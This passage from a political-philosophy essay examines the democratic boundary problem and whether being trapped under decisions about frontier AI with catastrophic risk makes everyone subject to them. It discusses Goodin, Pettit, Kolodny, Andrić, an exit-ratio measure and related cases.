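# When unavoidable exposure to a decision becomes subjection to it, and whether catastrophic AI risk is such a case

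## Being affected by a decision and being subject to it

Democratic theorists distinguish between the people a decision affects and the people who are subject to it. Suppose a rich country pays its farmers to grow more grain than it needs, then sells the surplus abroad for less than it cost to produce. A farmer in an importing country cannot match the price and loses his farm. A shopkeeper in the exporting country has to obey its laws, including those on taxes and opening hours, or face a fine or prison. The grain policy has affected the farmer much more than most of those laws will ever affect the shopkeeper. Yet most people who believe in democracy think the shopkeeper should have a vote in that country's elections, and few think the farmer should.

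The usual explanation is that the country governs the shopkeeper and only harms the farmer. It may owe the farmer compensation or a better policy, but not a vote. According to one argument, however, people become subject to a decision, and are no longer just affected by it, when they cannot escape its effects, those effects govern their basic chances in life, and nobody can undo them. Decisions about advanced AI are the obvious modern candidate.

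### The boundary problem

The boundary problem, as political theorists call it, is the question of who is entitled to take part in which democratic decisions. When Stockholm held a local referendum on congestion charges, only city residents could vote, though many people thought regular commuters from the suburbs should have been able to as well. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius discusses this case alongside a graver one, the settlement in Northern Ireland. Voters in Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic approved the Good Friday Agreement by referendum, while the government spoke for the citizens of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a referendum of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called either of those electorates arbitrary. Both could be sincere democrats, but that would not help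 them agree on who should vote.

Taking a vote would not settle who should get to vote either, because someone would first have to decide who votes on that question, and the same problem would recur without end. Frederick Whelan, whose 1983 paper gave the problem its name, concluded that democratic theory could not solve it. Robert Dahl, who had raised it in the 1970s, was nearly as pessimistic. Arrhenius does not share their pessimism, and most of the debate since has been about two proposed answers.

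### Everyone whose interests are at stake

The all-affected principle is the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. It comes from a maxim of Roman law, which Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, quote from the emperor Justinian's code: "what touches all similarly must be approved by all". Writers now usually shorten the first half to "what touches all", which omits "similarly" and perhaps a limit the word placed on the maxim. Dahl proposed the modern version in 1970, arguing that people affected by a government's decisions should have a right to participate in that government. He thought this was very likely the best general principle anyone would find, but he almost immediately began listing its awkward consequences. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people ought to vote in US elections because of how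 those elections affected his country.

The ruined farmer seems like someone the principle would benefit. Robert Goodin, its most radical defender, lists dumping farm surpluses alongside waging war as ways states directly affect foreigners, in a chapter of Fung and Gray (2024), *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*.

How far the principle reaches depends on what "affects" means. On the most modest reading, only people whose situation the decision actually changes are entitled to a say. Goodin (2007) argued that this reading is incoherent, and Lagerspetz (2015) reconstructs the argument in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. In a choice between two options, one might change only Ann's situation and the other only Ben's. On this reading, Ann alone should have voted if the first option wins, and Ben alone if the second wins, so nobody can draw up the list of voters until the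 vote is over. The grain policy has the same structure, because the foreign farmer suffers if the government dumps the surplus, and taxpayers at home suffer if it stores the surplus at public expense.

The natural repair is to include everyone whom any of the options would affect. That is better, but somebody chose those options and could have chosen others. Money or time spent on one thing could have gone to something else, which could have helped or hurt almost anyone. Goodin therefore counts every interest that any possible decision, on any possible agenda, might affect. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, makes this condition precise. On his formulation, a person should be entitled to take part in a decision if and only if some available alternative, whether or not it was on the agenda, could leave that person better or worse off than another would.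 Almost everyone meets that condition for almost every decision. Goodin accepts that, ideally, nearly every person alive would have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

He also admits that this is not practical, and asks for the nearest feasible arrangement. His more recent chapter describes a step in that direction, a higher tier of government with limited powers in which everyone whom states affect or subject across their borders would have one vote. Lagerspetz thinks the retreat to approximations shows that the all-affected principle can't do what attracted people to it, which was to settle where one electorate should stop and another begin. Goodin's ideal case has no such boundaries, so any workable version has to get them from some other source.

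Lagerspetz's second worry is about letting in too many people. If a decision matters to a thousand people and a million others can also vote on it, the million could outvote the thousand. Goodin had argued that extra voters do no harm, since people with nothing at stake will vote more or less at random and cancel each other out, but real voters act on prejudice and on nosy preferences about how strangers should live. Careful statements of both principles therefore specify who should be left out as well as who should be let in.

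Not everyone accepts Goodin's first step. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the actual-effects reading against the charge of incoherence. Others keep the principle but count fewer interests. Mark Warren's reading makes the principle much less absurd. He counts only significant effects on a person's ability to develop their capacities and govern their own life, and he lets the claim to inclusion grow with the size of the effect. He also thinks people can have a say without a vote, through standing in court, a public consultation, protest, representation by an advocacy group, or the power to leave.

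One complaint remains even after narrowing. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, points out that job candidates may have a great deal at stake in the choice, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. The same goes for the employees of firms bidding for a government contract. These people are entitled to have the committee or the ministry give their interests proper weight, but not to share in making the decision. If the farmer's case is like theirs, he can complain about how the exporting country treated him, but not about who was on its electoral roll.

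### Everyone under rule

Under the all-subjected principle, everyone subject to a decision, and no one else, should have a say in it. This principle, too, goes back to Dahl, who wrote in 1989 that the electorate should include all adults subject to an association's binding collective decisions. Subjection means being under another's rule, but theorists disagree about what that requires.

On the legal-obligation version, a person is subject to a decision if it legally binds her, even if no one would catch her breaking it. On the coercion version, she is subject if the state that carries out the decision can force her to comply or punish her when she doesn't. Andrić treats these as the two basic views. Arash Abizadeh's wording covers everyone subjected to the exercise of political power, and leaves open whether that power must take the form of a law or a threat.

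The shopkeeper is subject on all three versions, and would be even if she held a foreign passport. The farmer is not subject on the first two, because the exporting country's laws don't require him to do anything and no police will come if he keeps growing grain. It is debatable whether the exporting country exercises political power over him.

The all-subjected principle looks tidier than the all-affected principle, but it also has difficult cases. Tourists have to obey the local law on election day, so the principle seems to give them a vote. Many states also claim the right to prosecute foreigners living abroad for certain crimes, such as terrorism or counterfeiting the state's currency, and Goodin infers that the all-subjected principle, too, would enfranchise a vast number of outsiders. Andrić replies that states could avoid this by no longer making laws for the whole world. They could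 not avoid the problem of possible effects in the same way, because even a state that passed no laws would affect everyone through the laws it might have passed. Miller replies instead that few people outside the United States have any idea which American laws they could hypothetically break, and that such a remote threat does not govern anybody's life. He distinguishes subjection from merely being affected by its "life-shaping character", because a large set of enforced rules opens some paths to a person and closes others.

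Andrić rejects both the legal-obligation version and the coercion version. His counterexample to the legal-obligation version is a country called Lazyland, which doesn't want to write its own traffic laws and so passes a single law adopting whatever traffic laws its neighbour, Bureaucracia, has. When Bureaucracia debates a speed limit, its decision will legally bind every driver in Lazyland, and the Lazylanders hate the idea. Yet it would be strange to conclude that they are entitled to vote on it, since they bound themselves and Bureaucracia never presumed to govern them. They could also repeal their own law tomorrow, which suggests that whether people bound by a rule are being governed by those who made it depends partly on whether they have a way out.

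### Domination

Domination is being under another's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not the other ever uses it. The standard illustration is a slave with an indulgent master. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, draws the example from Roman thought, which held that the slave was unfree however much latitude the master gave, because everything the slave did depended on the master's continued permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* entry gives the root idea as being weak against uncontrolled strength, but there is considerable disagreement about what domination is beyond that. In 2023, for example, Niko Kolodny challenged the role that Pettit's tradition gives to freedom from domination.

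Domination and subjection are easy to confuse. Miller treats domination as a danger that subjection brings, and the vote as partial protection against it. If he is right, a shopkeeper who has the vote and lives under decent courts is subject to the law but more or less free of domination. On the legal-obligation version, domination can also exist without subjection. The exporting country might have unchecked power to ruin the farmer whenever it likes, yet never address a law to him. Anyone who argues that a power rules people because it dominates them has to explain why no law is needed.

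### The exposure argument

Fung and Gray begin their introduction with the plot of Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the upper atmosphere with an enormous gun. Some places get milder weather and others get worse storms. The billionaire is not a government and neither commands nor threatens the people under the storms, but they cannot escape the atmosphere the project changes. The all-affected principle entitles all of them to a say, while the legal-obligation version of the all-subjected principle does not. It seems a bit inadequate to say only that the project affects their interests, as a hiring decision affects a job candidate's. The exposure argument is an attempt to identify what that description leaves out.

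A few terms have fixed meanings here. Exit is leaving the reach of a power, which may be easy, difficult or practically impossible. Exposure is inescapable when a person can do nothing to avoid or materially reduce it. Basic life prospects are a person's chances of survival, health, liberty and the means to shape a life. A decision or outcome is irreversible if nobody can undo or repair it later. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control.

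1. If a person cannot exit a power, the power's effects on that person amount to subjection,
2. provided that the power controls basic life prospects.
3. Irreversibility closes the remaining ways out, such as waiting, repeal and compensation.
4. Exposure to a sufficient chance of catastrophe counts before any harm occurs.
5. Rule needs nothing further, such as commands or threats.
6. Some decisions about frontier AI expose everyone in this way.

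So everyone is subject to those decisions.

The argument needs the proviso about basic life prospects because being unable to escape a decision's effects is not enough to make someone subject to it. If a town paints its only bridge an ugly color, the residents cannot avoid seeing it, but nobody would say that whoever chose the color rules them. The argument needs the premise about irreversibility because people can escape a power's reach without moving away. The farmer cannot leave the world grain market, but he can hope that the exporting country's next government scraps the subsidy, or he can take compensation and plant something else. Someone killed by the decision can do none of these things. The premise about risk is needed because no AI catastrophe has happened, so an argument about harms alone would have nothing to apply to. That premise also uses the word "sufficient" in place of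 a number that someone would have to supply.

If being trapped under a power over one's basic life prospects is enough for subjection, it follows that rule requires nothing further. That conclusion is still worth stating separately, because many people will reject it. A critic can agree that being trapped makes subjection worse, and even that nobody is subject to a power they can easily leave, but still deny that trapped people are subject to anything until someone claims the authority to direct them.

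The conclusion is only about subjection. Deriving a right to a say also requires the all-subjected principle. Even then, the remedy stays partly open, because Miller distinguishes who belongs to the deciding body, whom its decisions apply to, and which matters it may decide, and these may not match. If a small group makes decisions to which everyone is subject, one could widen the group or take those decisions off its agenda.

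### Who holds the premises

Nobody appears to have defended all six premises together. Most of them have defenders nearby, often of something a little weaker.

Sean Gray's view of exit is the closest to the exposure argument. Gray objects to undemocratic exclusion both as domination and as what he calls usurpation, which is having one's judgment displaced on a matter that is wholly or equally one's own to decide. He holds that people have an unqualified right to an equal say in decisions a relationship imposes on their behalf, and that this applies "double, if there is no realistic possibility of exit". Gray therefore treats the lack of an exit as strengthening a claim people already have, whereas the exposure argument relies on it to turn effects into subjection in the first place.

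The premise about basic life prospects is better supported. Miller's remark that subjection shapes people's lives and Warren's focus on essential interests both suggest it, and Ian Shapiro goes further than either. In *Sobre la no-dominación* (2012), the Spanish translation of an essay on non-domination, he argues that people have basic interests in the security, nutrition, health and education they need to develop and live as normal adults. Anyone who controls the resources another person needs for those interests has power over that person, and democratic constraints should be tighter where such interests are at stake. But according to LSE's *Book Review Politics Against Domination by Ian Shapiro* (2016), Shapiro takes domination to involve an illicit use of power to control other people's choices. This makes his account harder to apply to exposure, because exposing people to a danger need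 not control their choices.

The premise about irreversibility, as a claim about subjection, was added to complete the argument, and so, mostly, was the premise about risk. Two well-known positions are close to the premise about risk. Pettit holds that a slave is unfree even before the master interferes, so on his view an unused power counts. Goodin's version of the all-affected principle counts effects that may never happen. But Pettit's master could choose to interfere, whereas much catastrophic AI risk is the risk of an accident that nobody chooses, and Goodin's possible effects make a person affected, which is a weaker status than being subject to a decision.

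Beckman (2023) opposes the claim that rule needs nothing further, though Gray gives it a little support by denying that domination is a matter of coercion. *The Boundaries of Democracy* defines a subject as someone for whom a decision is made and who is expected to comply with it. This definition is broad enough to cover chess federations and scout clubs as well as states, but it counts against the exposure argument. For Beckman, democracy is concerned with rules that claim authority over someone's conduct, and a decision does not fall within that concern just because it affects, coerces or dominates people. An AI company that trains a dangerous model has not told the public to do anything, so on this definition the public is not subject to its decision, however great the danger.

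The nearest published claim about AI is in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which rates AI governance schemes. It gives the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies a failing grade for non-domination because the people affected have no way to contest a company's decision to release a model, and it calls this domination in Pettit's precise sense. One of its examples is Anthropic's revision of its own safety policy without consulting affected parties, safety researchers or government bodies. This charge rests on people's lack of control, so it would hold even if they could easily avoid the models or undo any damage the models did. It therefore supports the view that AI companies dominate the public, but it doesn't show that inescapable and irreversible exposure makes this domination.

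### Three things "collapse" could mean

If the exposure argument works, the distinction between being affected by a decision and being subject to it may seem to collapse. That could mean at least three things, and some are much stronger claims than others.

The same people could be both affected by a decision and subject to it, even though the two terms differ in meaning. Goodin imagines a closed society, rather like Japan before Commodore Perry's ships arrived, whose government affects nobody outside its territory and makes no laws for anyone outside it. Everyone the government affects is also subject to it, so giving a vote to everyone affected would produce the same electorate as giving one to everyone subject. This match depends on the country's isolation and ends when the isolation does. A decision that put all of humanity at risk might similarly make everyone both affected and subject,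 but for separate reasons.

It could mean that being affected and being subject give people equally strong claims to a say. This doesn't require that the same people be in both groups. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a rule that weights each person's vote in proportion to how much the decision affects that person's interests, relative to its effect on everyone else's. The farmer who stands to lose everything could then have a stronger claim over the grain policy than a shopkeeper who will barely notice it, and nobody would need to show that the farmer is subject to anyone's rule. Warren finds the reasoning behind proportional votes compelling but thinks they are hopeless in practice, because citizens would see unequal votes as sorting them into classes. He would keep votes equal and let other kinds of influence vary with the stakes. If he is right, two equally strong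 claims might call for different things, such as a ballot for one person and a hearing for another.

The most ambitious meaning is that subjection is just being affected to a high degree. Goodin and Arrhenius come near to this in *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) when they suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle. Ordinary cases make it hard to believe. Lagerspetz observes that, as a middle-aged academic with little property, he is in no position either to obey or to disobey many of the laws of Finland. He is subject to these laws, but they hardly affect him. The farmer, by contrast, is greatly affected by a decision without being subject to it. The exposure argument also fits poorly with this meaning, since it implies that two people can stand to lose exactly the same thing from a decision when only the one who has no way out is subject to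 it.

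## Whether subjection depends on being unable to leave

According to the first premise of the exposure argument, a power's effects on a person amount to subjection if the person cannot exit that power. Many philosophers and political scientists think being able to leave makes a moral difference, but they disagree about what the difference is. Some think that staying shows consent. Others think that the threat of leaving makes powerful people behave better, or that people who can leave depend less on whoever is in charge. Most of the support for the premise comes from this last idea.

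### What leaving is supposed to do

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who enjoys a government's protection tacitly consents to obey it while they are there. Owning land, lodging for a week or just travelling on the highway is enough. Someone who has consented only in this way may give up their property and leave. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about staying. He compared the peasant to a man who is carried onto a ship asleep and wakes up at sea. On Locke's reasoning, the man consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, though his only alternative is to jump into the ocean and drown.

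Hume's reply is hard to answer, but it helps the exposure argument less than it might seem to. Locke thought the traveller was under the government's authority while he stayed, and that his freedom to leave helped make that authority legitimate. Taking away that freedom undermines the justification, but it doesn't create the authority. The captain has authority over the passenger who can't leave, but also over the one who bought a ticket and can get off at the next port.

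The idea that people can restrain the powerful by being able to leave owes most to the economist Albert Hirschman. His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) compared two responses to a failing firm, school or government. People can leave (exit), or they can stay and complain (voice). Democratic theorists have mostly studied voice. In *Voting with Your Feet*, Warren (2011) thinks they have neglected a form of power that takes little effort to use and is especially useful to people nobody listens to. If enough people can leave, elites have to be more responsive and monopolies lose some of their power.

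Taylor (2017), in *Exit Left*, makes a similar case within republicanism, the tradition Pettit helped revive, which treats freedom as the absence of domination. In Pettit's example, someone with a drinking problem gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard, to be returned only on twenty-four hours' notice. The friend's refusal to return it sooner is interference but not domination, because the drinker asked for it. Taylor points out that the drinker could get the same protection without instructing anyone, if many key-holders competed for the job and he could drop any who did it badly. A credible threat to leave may be enough. For example, a wife who could get a divorce, a job and somewhere to live is more likely to talk back to a domineering husband.

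Taylor says this holds only if the law allows people to leave, they can afford to, and their leaving would hurt whoever would otherwise abuse them. A tourist who dislikes a country's police can fly home, but the police lose nothing when he does. Easy exit for some people can make things worse for others. Hirschman's examples were rich families who moved their children from public schools to private ones, and middle-class black families who left the inner cities after desegregation. In both cases, the people who left were those best placed to complain. Taylor thinks that as leaving gets easier, the most vulnerable people probably become less secure at first, and become safer only once they too can afford to leave. He would therefore help them leave, for example with relocation vouchers or a basic income.

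In 2017, William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder came close to concluding that people with no way out have no power at all. In their formal model, a government that takes something from its citizens gives way only to those who could leave and whom it depends on. Their example is the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic cabinets kept taxes on invested capital low, because the family could have moved its money abroad.

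But their model assumes that people have already organised, and being trapped is one reason people organise. If a dictator multiplies the price of water by five, nobody can switch to drinking something else, so many people have a reason to protest at once. A cautious ruler will watch for the first signs of protest and back down early. If people can buy a way out for a moderate sum, some will leave quietly, and the rest may never be numerous enough to be heard. Governments may therefore be most responsive when leaving is almost free or almost impossible, and least responsive in between. This pattern is based on theory and a few examples rather than measurement, and it depends on people having time to protest before the worst happens. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that people who can't leave are powerless.

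The idea about dependence comes closer to supporting the exposure argument. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Frank Lovett measures people's dependence on a relationship by how much they would expect to lose by leaving it. A worker who would lose her visa and her home if she quit depends on her employer far more than one who could start a similar job tomorrow. Taylor finds the same idea in Adam Smith, who observed that a tradesman with a thousand customers is a little obliged to all of them but not absolutely dependent on any one.

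For Lovett, though, dependence is only one condition of domination. The other party must also be more powerful and able to use that power arbitrarily. If people can leave without losing anything, they aren't dependent and so aren't dominated. When all three conditions hold, domination gets worse as leaving becomes harder. Being unable to leave makes dependence as great as it can be, but it doesn't produce domination without the other two conditions.

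Niko Kolodny gives exit a similar role. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he holds that various features can temper inequalities of power and status, making them less objectionable or not objectionable at all. Icardi (2025) lists several of these features in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*. The inequality may arise only in a chance encounter, hold only in one setting, as between flight attendants and passengers, or cover only certain matters, as between teachers and students. Or the person at the lower end may be able to leave the relationship.

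It is less clear how easy leaving must be. In Pettit's account of the view, the inequality has to be "readily escapable". Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, sets a higher bar and writes of a disparity that a person can avoid without cost. The difference matters because leaving almost always involves some loss. Icardi imagines an employer who offers terrible work at very low pay to an unemployed person, who can in principle refuse. Icardi suspects that, on Kolodny's theory, there would therefore be little to object to. That conclusion would be mistaken if refusing meant going hungry, and Sharp's stricter wording avoids it.

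States do badly if the test is whether people can leave. Pettit quotes Kolodny's description of the state's power as "final and inescapable", and his remark that nobody can realistically get outside the jurisdiction of every state. In response, Kolodny looks for ways other than exit to stop officials from becoming everyone else's superiors. One is to give people an equal chance to influence what officials do, which on this view can partly substitute for being able to leave.

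Gray likewise treats being unable to leave as strengthening a claim that people already have. In one of his cases, the International Monetary Fund steps in to manage a country's fiscal policy, and the citizens must sustain that policy although they had no part in making it. A family living below a badly built dam differs from these citizens because nobody is making it help sustain anything.

### Measuring how escapable a danger is

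Lovett's measure works well for jobs and marriages, where the main question is what a person would lose by going. With dangers one also needs to know how much safer leaving would make them. A simple ratio captures this:

**exit ratio = chance of harm after the best available exit ÷ chance of harm if one stays**

A ratio of 0 means that leaving removes the danger, and a ratio of 1 means that leaving makes no difference. Exposure is inescapable when the ratio is at or very near 1. The numbers below are invented to show how the ratio behaves.

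| Case | Harm | Chance if one stays | Best available exit | Chance after exit | Exit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist in a country with brutal police | Wrongful arrest this month | 1 in 1,000 | Flying home tonight | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| Family with savings, below a dam | Drowning within ten years | 1 in 100 | Moving uphill and visiting the valley | 1 in 2,000 | 0.05 |
| Family without savings, below the same dam | Drowning within ten years | 1 in 100 | Sleeping upstairs | 1 in 125 | 0.8 |
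| Anyone facing a worldwide catastrophe | Death within ten years | 1 in 100 | A stocked shelter on a remote island | 1 in 105 | 0.95 |

The two families live under the same dam, and the same engineer decides how to maintain it, but one family can more or less escape the danger and the other can't. Whether a danger is inescapable therefore depends on the person as well as the danger, and it depends heavily on money. The shelter on the remote island isn't available to almost everyone either, so for them the ratio in the last row is 1.

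Calling an exit "available" involves an unstated judgment about how much a person should have to give up to use it. One could make this explicit by calculating the ratio separately for each amount a person might be prepared to lose. For the poorer family, it might be 0.8 if they give up nothing and 0.05 if they give up everything they own. A power is readily escapable if the ratio drops close to 0 for a small loss, and strictly inescapable if it stays close to 1 however much the person gives up. Most of the powers people live under are somewhere in between. How much a person should have to give up before an exit stops counting as available can't be calculated, because it depends on what people can reasonably demand of each other.

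Hume's passenger shows that the calculation also has to include the dangers of escaping. Suppose the captain is violent, and the passenger has a 1 in 50 chance of dying if he stays aboard. Jumping would put him beyond the captain's reach, but he would almost certainly drown, so his chance of dying would be nearly fifty times higher. Staying is his best option, so his ratio is 1.

A high exit ratio also doesn't mean that a danger is large. If the chance of an asteroid killing everyone next year were 1 in 100 million, the exit ratio would be 1. Yet even after moving uphill, the richer family would be 50,000 times more likely to drown within ten years than to be killed by the asteroid next year. If inescapability alone were enough for subjection, anyone who created even the slightest worldwide risk would count as ruling humanity. The exposure argument needs its other premises to avoid this conclusion.

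### People who could leave

The tourist's ratio is tiny, yet the host country plainly governs the tourist for as long as the holiday lasts. Andrić accepts this, although it is awkward for any theory of who should vote. He thinks that being governed, even briefly, is a reason to give tourists a say, but not a good enough one overall.

In *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson discusses the view, common among economists, that employers have no real authority over their workers because the workers can always quit. She replies that one might as well say Mussolini was not a dictator because Italians could emigrate. Her comparison is fair as far as subjection goes. An Italian with a passport, savings and family abroad could end his subjection to the fascist regime by leaving, but he was subject to it until he did.

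Being unable to leave is therefore not necessary for subjection. The premise could still be true, because it states only what is enough for subjection and allows for other ways of being subject to a power. But it can't be defended by arguing that ruling people simply consists in trapping them, since a government rules tourists and would-be emigrants without trapping them.

The emigrant's case also makes it unclear what a person has to be able to leave. Taylor concedes that escaping an abusive national government is very hard for everyone except large corporations and a global elite, and even those who manage it usually end up under another. The exit ratio for harm by Mussolini's police may be low while the ratio for harm by some police force or other stays fairly high. Workers who can leave any particular boss but can't live without one are in the same position. The premise makes more sense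 if it refers to one particular power. Otherwise nearly everyone is trapped under government in general, with nobody in particular from whom to demand a say.

### Traps with nobody in charge

The premise is false if it covers every force that people can't escape. A drought can determine whether a farming family eats, and the family may be too poor to move away. But the drought does not rule them, and there is nobody they could send a representative to.

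The obvious repair is to require that somebody control the effects. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, gives a reason for this when he discusses how a society's sexist norms can limit a woman's life. Icardi, following Dorothea Gädeke, wants to call this domination even where nobody can identify who dominates her. Kolodny answers that domination makes little sense unless some person, group or thing can be the dominator. He doesn't deny that she is worse off or that she has a legitimate complaint. If he is right, people can be trapped by other people's behaviour without being under anyone's power, because nobody decides what the behaviour as a whole will be.

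Pettit needs a similar restriction for his own theory. Kolodny had objected that on Pettit's view everyone is always dominated, because other people could band together and interfere with a person's life, and nobody can escape every group that might form. Pettit replies by distinguishing an existing agent that can interfere from the possibility that such an agent will come into existence. In his example, a person walks into a café full of hostile racists. If each customer knows that the others would back him up in driving the newcomer out, the group already has power over the newcomer. If none of them knows that the others are hostile too, the group doesn't have that power, though it might soon.

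Pettit also holds that agents must be aware of a power to have it in the full sense. The owner of the dam would not dominate the valley if he did not know that opening a gate would flood it. He might still be negligent, and the families below would be in just as much danger.

With this repair, the premise is that people are subject to a power when they can't exit it and some agent knowingly controls it. That excludes ordinary weather but includes the weather made by the billionaire in *Termination Shock*. A storm he causes may do the same damage as a natural one and have the same exit ratio, but people can ask him why he did it and demand that he stop. They can do the same with a factory owner who poisons a river, yet most people would call the owner a polluter rather than a ruler. Adding an agent therefore gives the victims someone to hold responsible, but it is less clear that it makes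 them that agent's subjects.

A mugger is a harder case for the repaired premise. A woman cornered by a mugger in a park can't get away, the mugger knows it, and her life is at stake. Pettit would say that he dominates her, even though he has only seized an opportunity. Gädeke, as Icardi explains her view, would say so only if something more lasting supported his power, such as norms that let men attack women with impunity. Either way, it would be absurd to propose giving the victim a vote on what the mugger does next. She should not have to share that decision with him, because he has no right to make it.

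Defenders of the exposure argument can accept this and say that she is subject to the mugger for a few minutes, and that the proper remedy for some kinds of subjection is to end them. This reply is consistent, but it makes duration matter. A ratio of 1 that lasts a lifetime resembles living under a government, while one that lasts two minutes does not.

### Brexit and the American presidency

Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, compares a decision she could escape with one she could not. As an Italian citizen who had lived in Britain for years, she had no vote in its 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, nor in that year's American presidential election. She could escape Brexit by moving back to the continent, which she eventually did. She doubts that anyone anywhere could escape the Trump presidency, given what it might mean for the climate and for war. She was much more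 anxious about the American result, but being left out of the Brexit vote bothered her considerably more than being left out of the American one.

If a claim to a say came mainly from having no exit, one would expect Valentini to feel the opposite. She gives two explanations. First, Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, while including everyone affected by an American election would be unworkable in the world as it is, and she doesn't think the United States can have wronged her by failing to do the impossible. Second, she had moved to Britain on the understanding that she would keep her rights as an EU citizen, and Britain was changing the terms without giving her a say. She admits that a critic could dispute this, because member states had always been entitled to leave the Union. She could perhaps also have become a British citizen, but many people in her position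 hadn't bothered because they thought their rights were safe.

Valentini treats her reactions to two votes as provisional data. This evidence is limited, although she thinks many people in her position felt the same. A defender of the premise could also use her first explanation against her. If she would have resented her exclusion from the American vote more had inclusion been feasible, being unable to leave may matter as much as the premise requires, and the practical limits on inclusion may be hiding its effect. She was also unusually able to leave Britain. She describes herself as fairly privileged, and a care worker with children in a British school might have found Brexit much harder to escape.

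Her second explanation is more of a problem for the premise, because it has little to do with exit. Someone can have a strong complaint about a decision that breaks an understanding on which they had built their life, even if they can leave, and perhaps even if leaving would be easy. Valentini concludes that no single principle settles who should decide, and that the answer depends on the values at stake and on what is workable. The comparison supports at least the weaker conclusion that the difficulty of escaping a decision is a poor guide to how strongly people can object to being left out of it.

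### Lazyland with the exit closed

The best support for the premise comes from Andrić's story about Lazyland, which borrows its traffic laws from Bureaucracia, though Andrić draws no lesson about exit. He extends the story so that Bureaucracian police patrol Lazyland's highways by agreement and fine speeding drivers. Bureaucracia's law then binds the Lazylanders, and its officers enforce it. Andrić still thinks the Lazylanders have no right to vote in Bureaucracia. He compares them to a man who decides to copy all of another man's purchases. If the other man buys a red hat, the copier has to buy one too, even if he would have preferred blue, but the other man has no duty to consult him. The Lazylanders imposed any loss of democracy on themselves, and they can repair it by repealing their law and cancelling the agreement.

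This explanation combines two facts, that the Lazylanders chose the arrangement and that they can end it. To separate them, suppose first that the Lazylanders' great-grandparents chose it freely, but that Bureaucracia would now invade if Lazyland repealed its law. The original choice then looks almost irrelevant, and it is natural to say that Bureaucracia rules Lazyland's roads. Suppose instead that Bureaucracia imposed its traffic code by conquest a century ago but has since lost interest, and that the Lazylanders could drop the code tomorrow but keep it because it works. It would be odd to say that Bureaucracia still rules them. In both variations, the present ability to leave seems to matter more than past consent.

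In the story, Lazyland can leave as a country, but a single Lazylander who hates the speed limit can't repeal the law alone. She can only persuade the others or move abroad. If the country can leave and she can't, her complaint seems to be against her fellow citizens, not Bureaucracia. It also seems to matter who is keeping the exit closed. Suppose Bureaucracia makes no threats, and Lazyland can't repeal its law only because its founders wrote an unamendable constitution. Bureaucracia's legislators may never think about Lazyland. The Lazylanders are just as trapped as they would be under threat of invasion, but it is harder to say that Bureaucracia rules them, and more tempting to blame the founders.

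Even so, the lack of an exit in this story does more than make a wrong worse. While the exit is open, Bureaucracia is only a neighbour whose laws the Lazylanders find convenient. Once Bureaucracia closes it by force, the same laws amount to rule. But the story contains a law from the start, so it shows that closing the exit can turn a binding rule into subjection. The exposure argument requires that closing the exit can turn mere effects into subjection, even where there may be no rule.

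To test that, we can replace the traffic code with a reservoir. Lazyland buys its water from Bureaucracia because this is cheaper than pumping its own, and it could go back to its wells at any time. Bureaucracia's decisions about how much water to release affect the Lazylanders, but nobody would say that Bureaucracia governs them. Then the wells run dry for good, leaving Bureaucracia as the only source. Bureaucracia still issues no orders to Lazyland, but its yearly vote on the reservoir now determines what the Lazylanders can plant and how many of them will have enough to eat.

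Many people will feel that this has become something like rule. Others will say that Bureaucracia has gained a frightening power to harm Lazyland, but will not rule it until it uses that power to tell Lazyland what to do. The intuition that this is rule is less stable than it was about the traffic law, and it may not come entirely from Lazyland's inability to leave, since hardly anyone would share it if Lazyland depended just as completely on Bureaucracia for ornamental fish.

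## Control over basic life prospects

Depending on a neighbour for drinking water seems like being ruled in a way that depending on it for ornamental fish does not. For this reason, the second premise of the exposure argument covers only powers that control basic life prospects. This requires both that something very important is at stake and that the power controls it rather than merely affecting it. Political philosophers have written a great deal about the stakes, mostly in debates about justice, and rather less about the control.

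### The basic structure

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that principles of justice apply mainly to what he called the basic structure of society. He meant its major institutions, such as the constitution, property law, the economy and the family, and how they divide rights, duties and the benefits of cooperation. One of his reasons was that these institutions affect people's lives profoundly and from the start. People don't choose the society they are born into. A landlord's daughter and a farmhand's daughter can expect very different lives before either has done anything, and their positions will also influence what they grow up to want.

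Rawls started from high stakes and the lack of an exit, as the exposure argument does, but drew a different conclusion. Since no society can literally be voluntary, he thought a society came closest when its principles were ones that free and equal people would have accepted under fair conditions. That agreement is hypothetical, so it doesn't by itself give anyone a say.

Abizadeh's *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion* (2007) distinguishes three readings of the basic structure, all with some support in Rawls's text. The basic structure could be the institutions that set the basic terms on which people cooperate (the cooperation reading), those that profoundly affect people's life chances (the pervasive impact reading), or those that coerce people (the coercion reading). In an isolated society these might be the same institutions, affecting the same people. But someone who has always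 been too ill to work, or who lives across a border, may contribute nothing to an economy whose rules determine how she lives.

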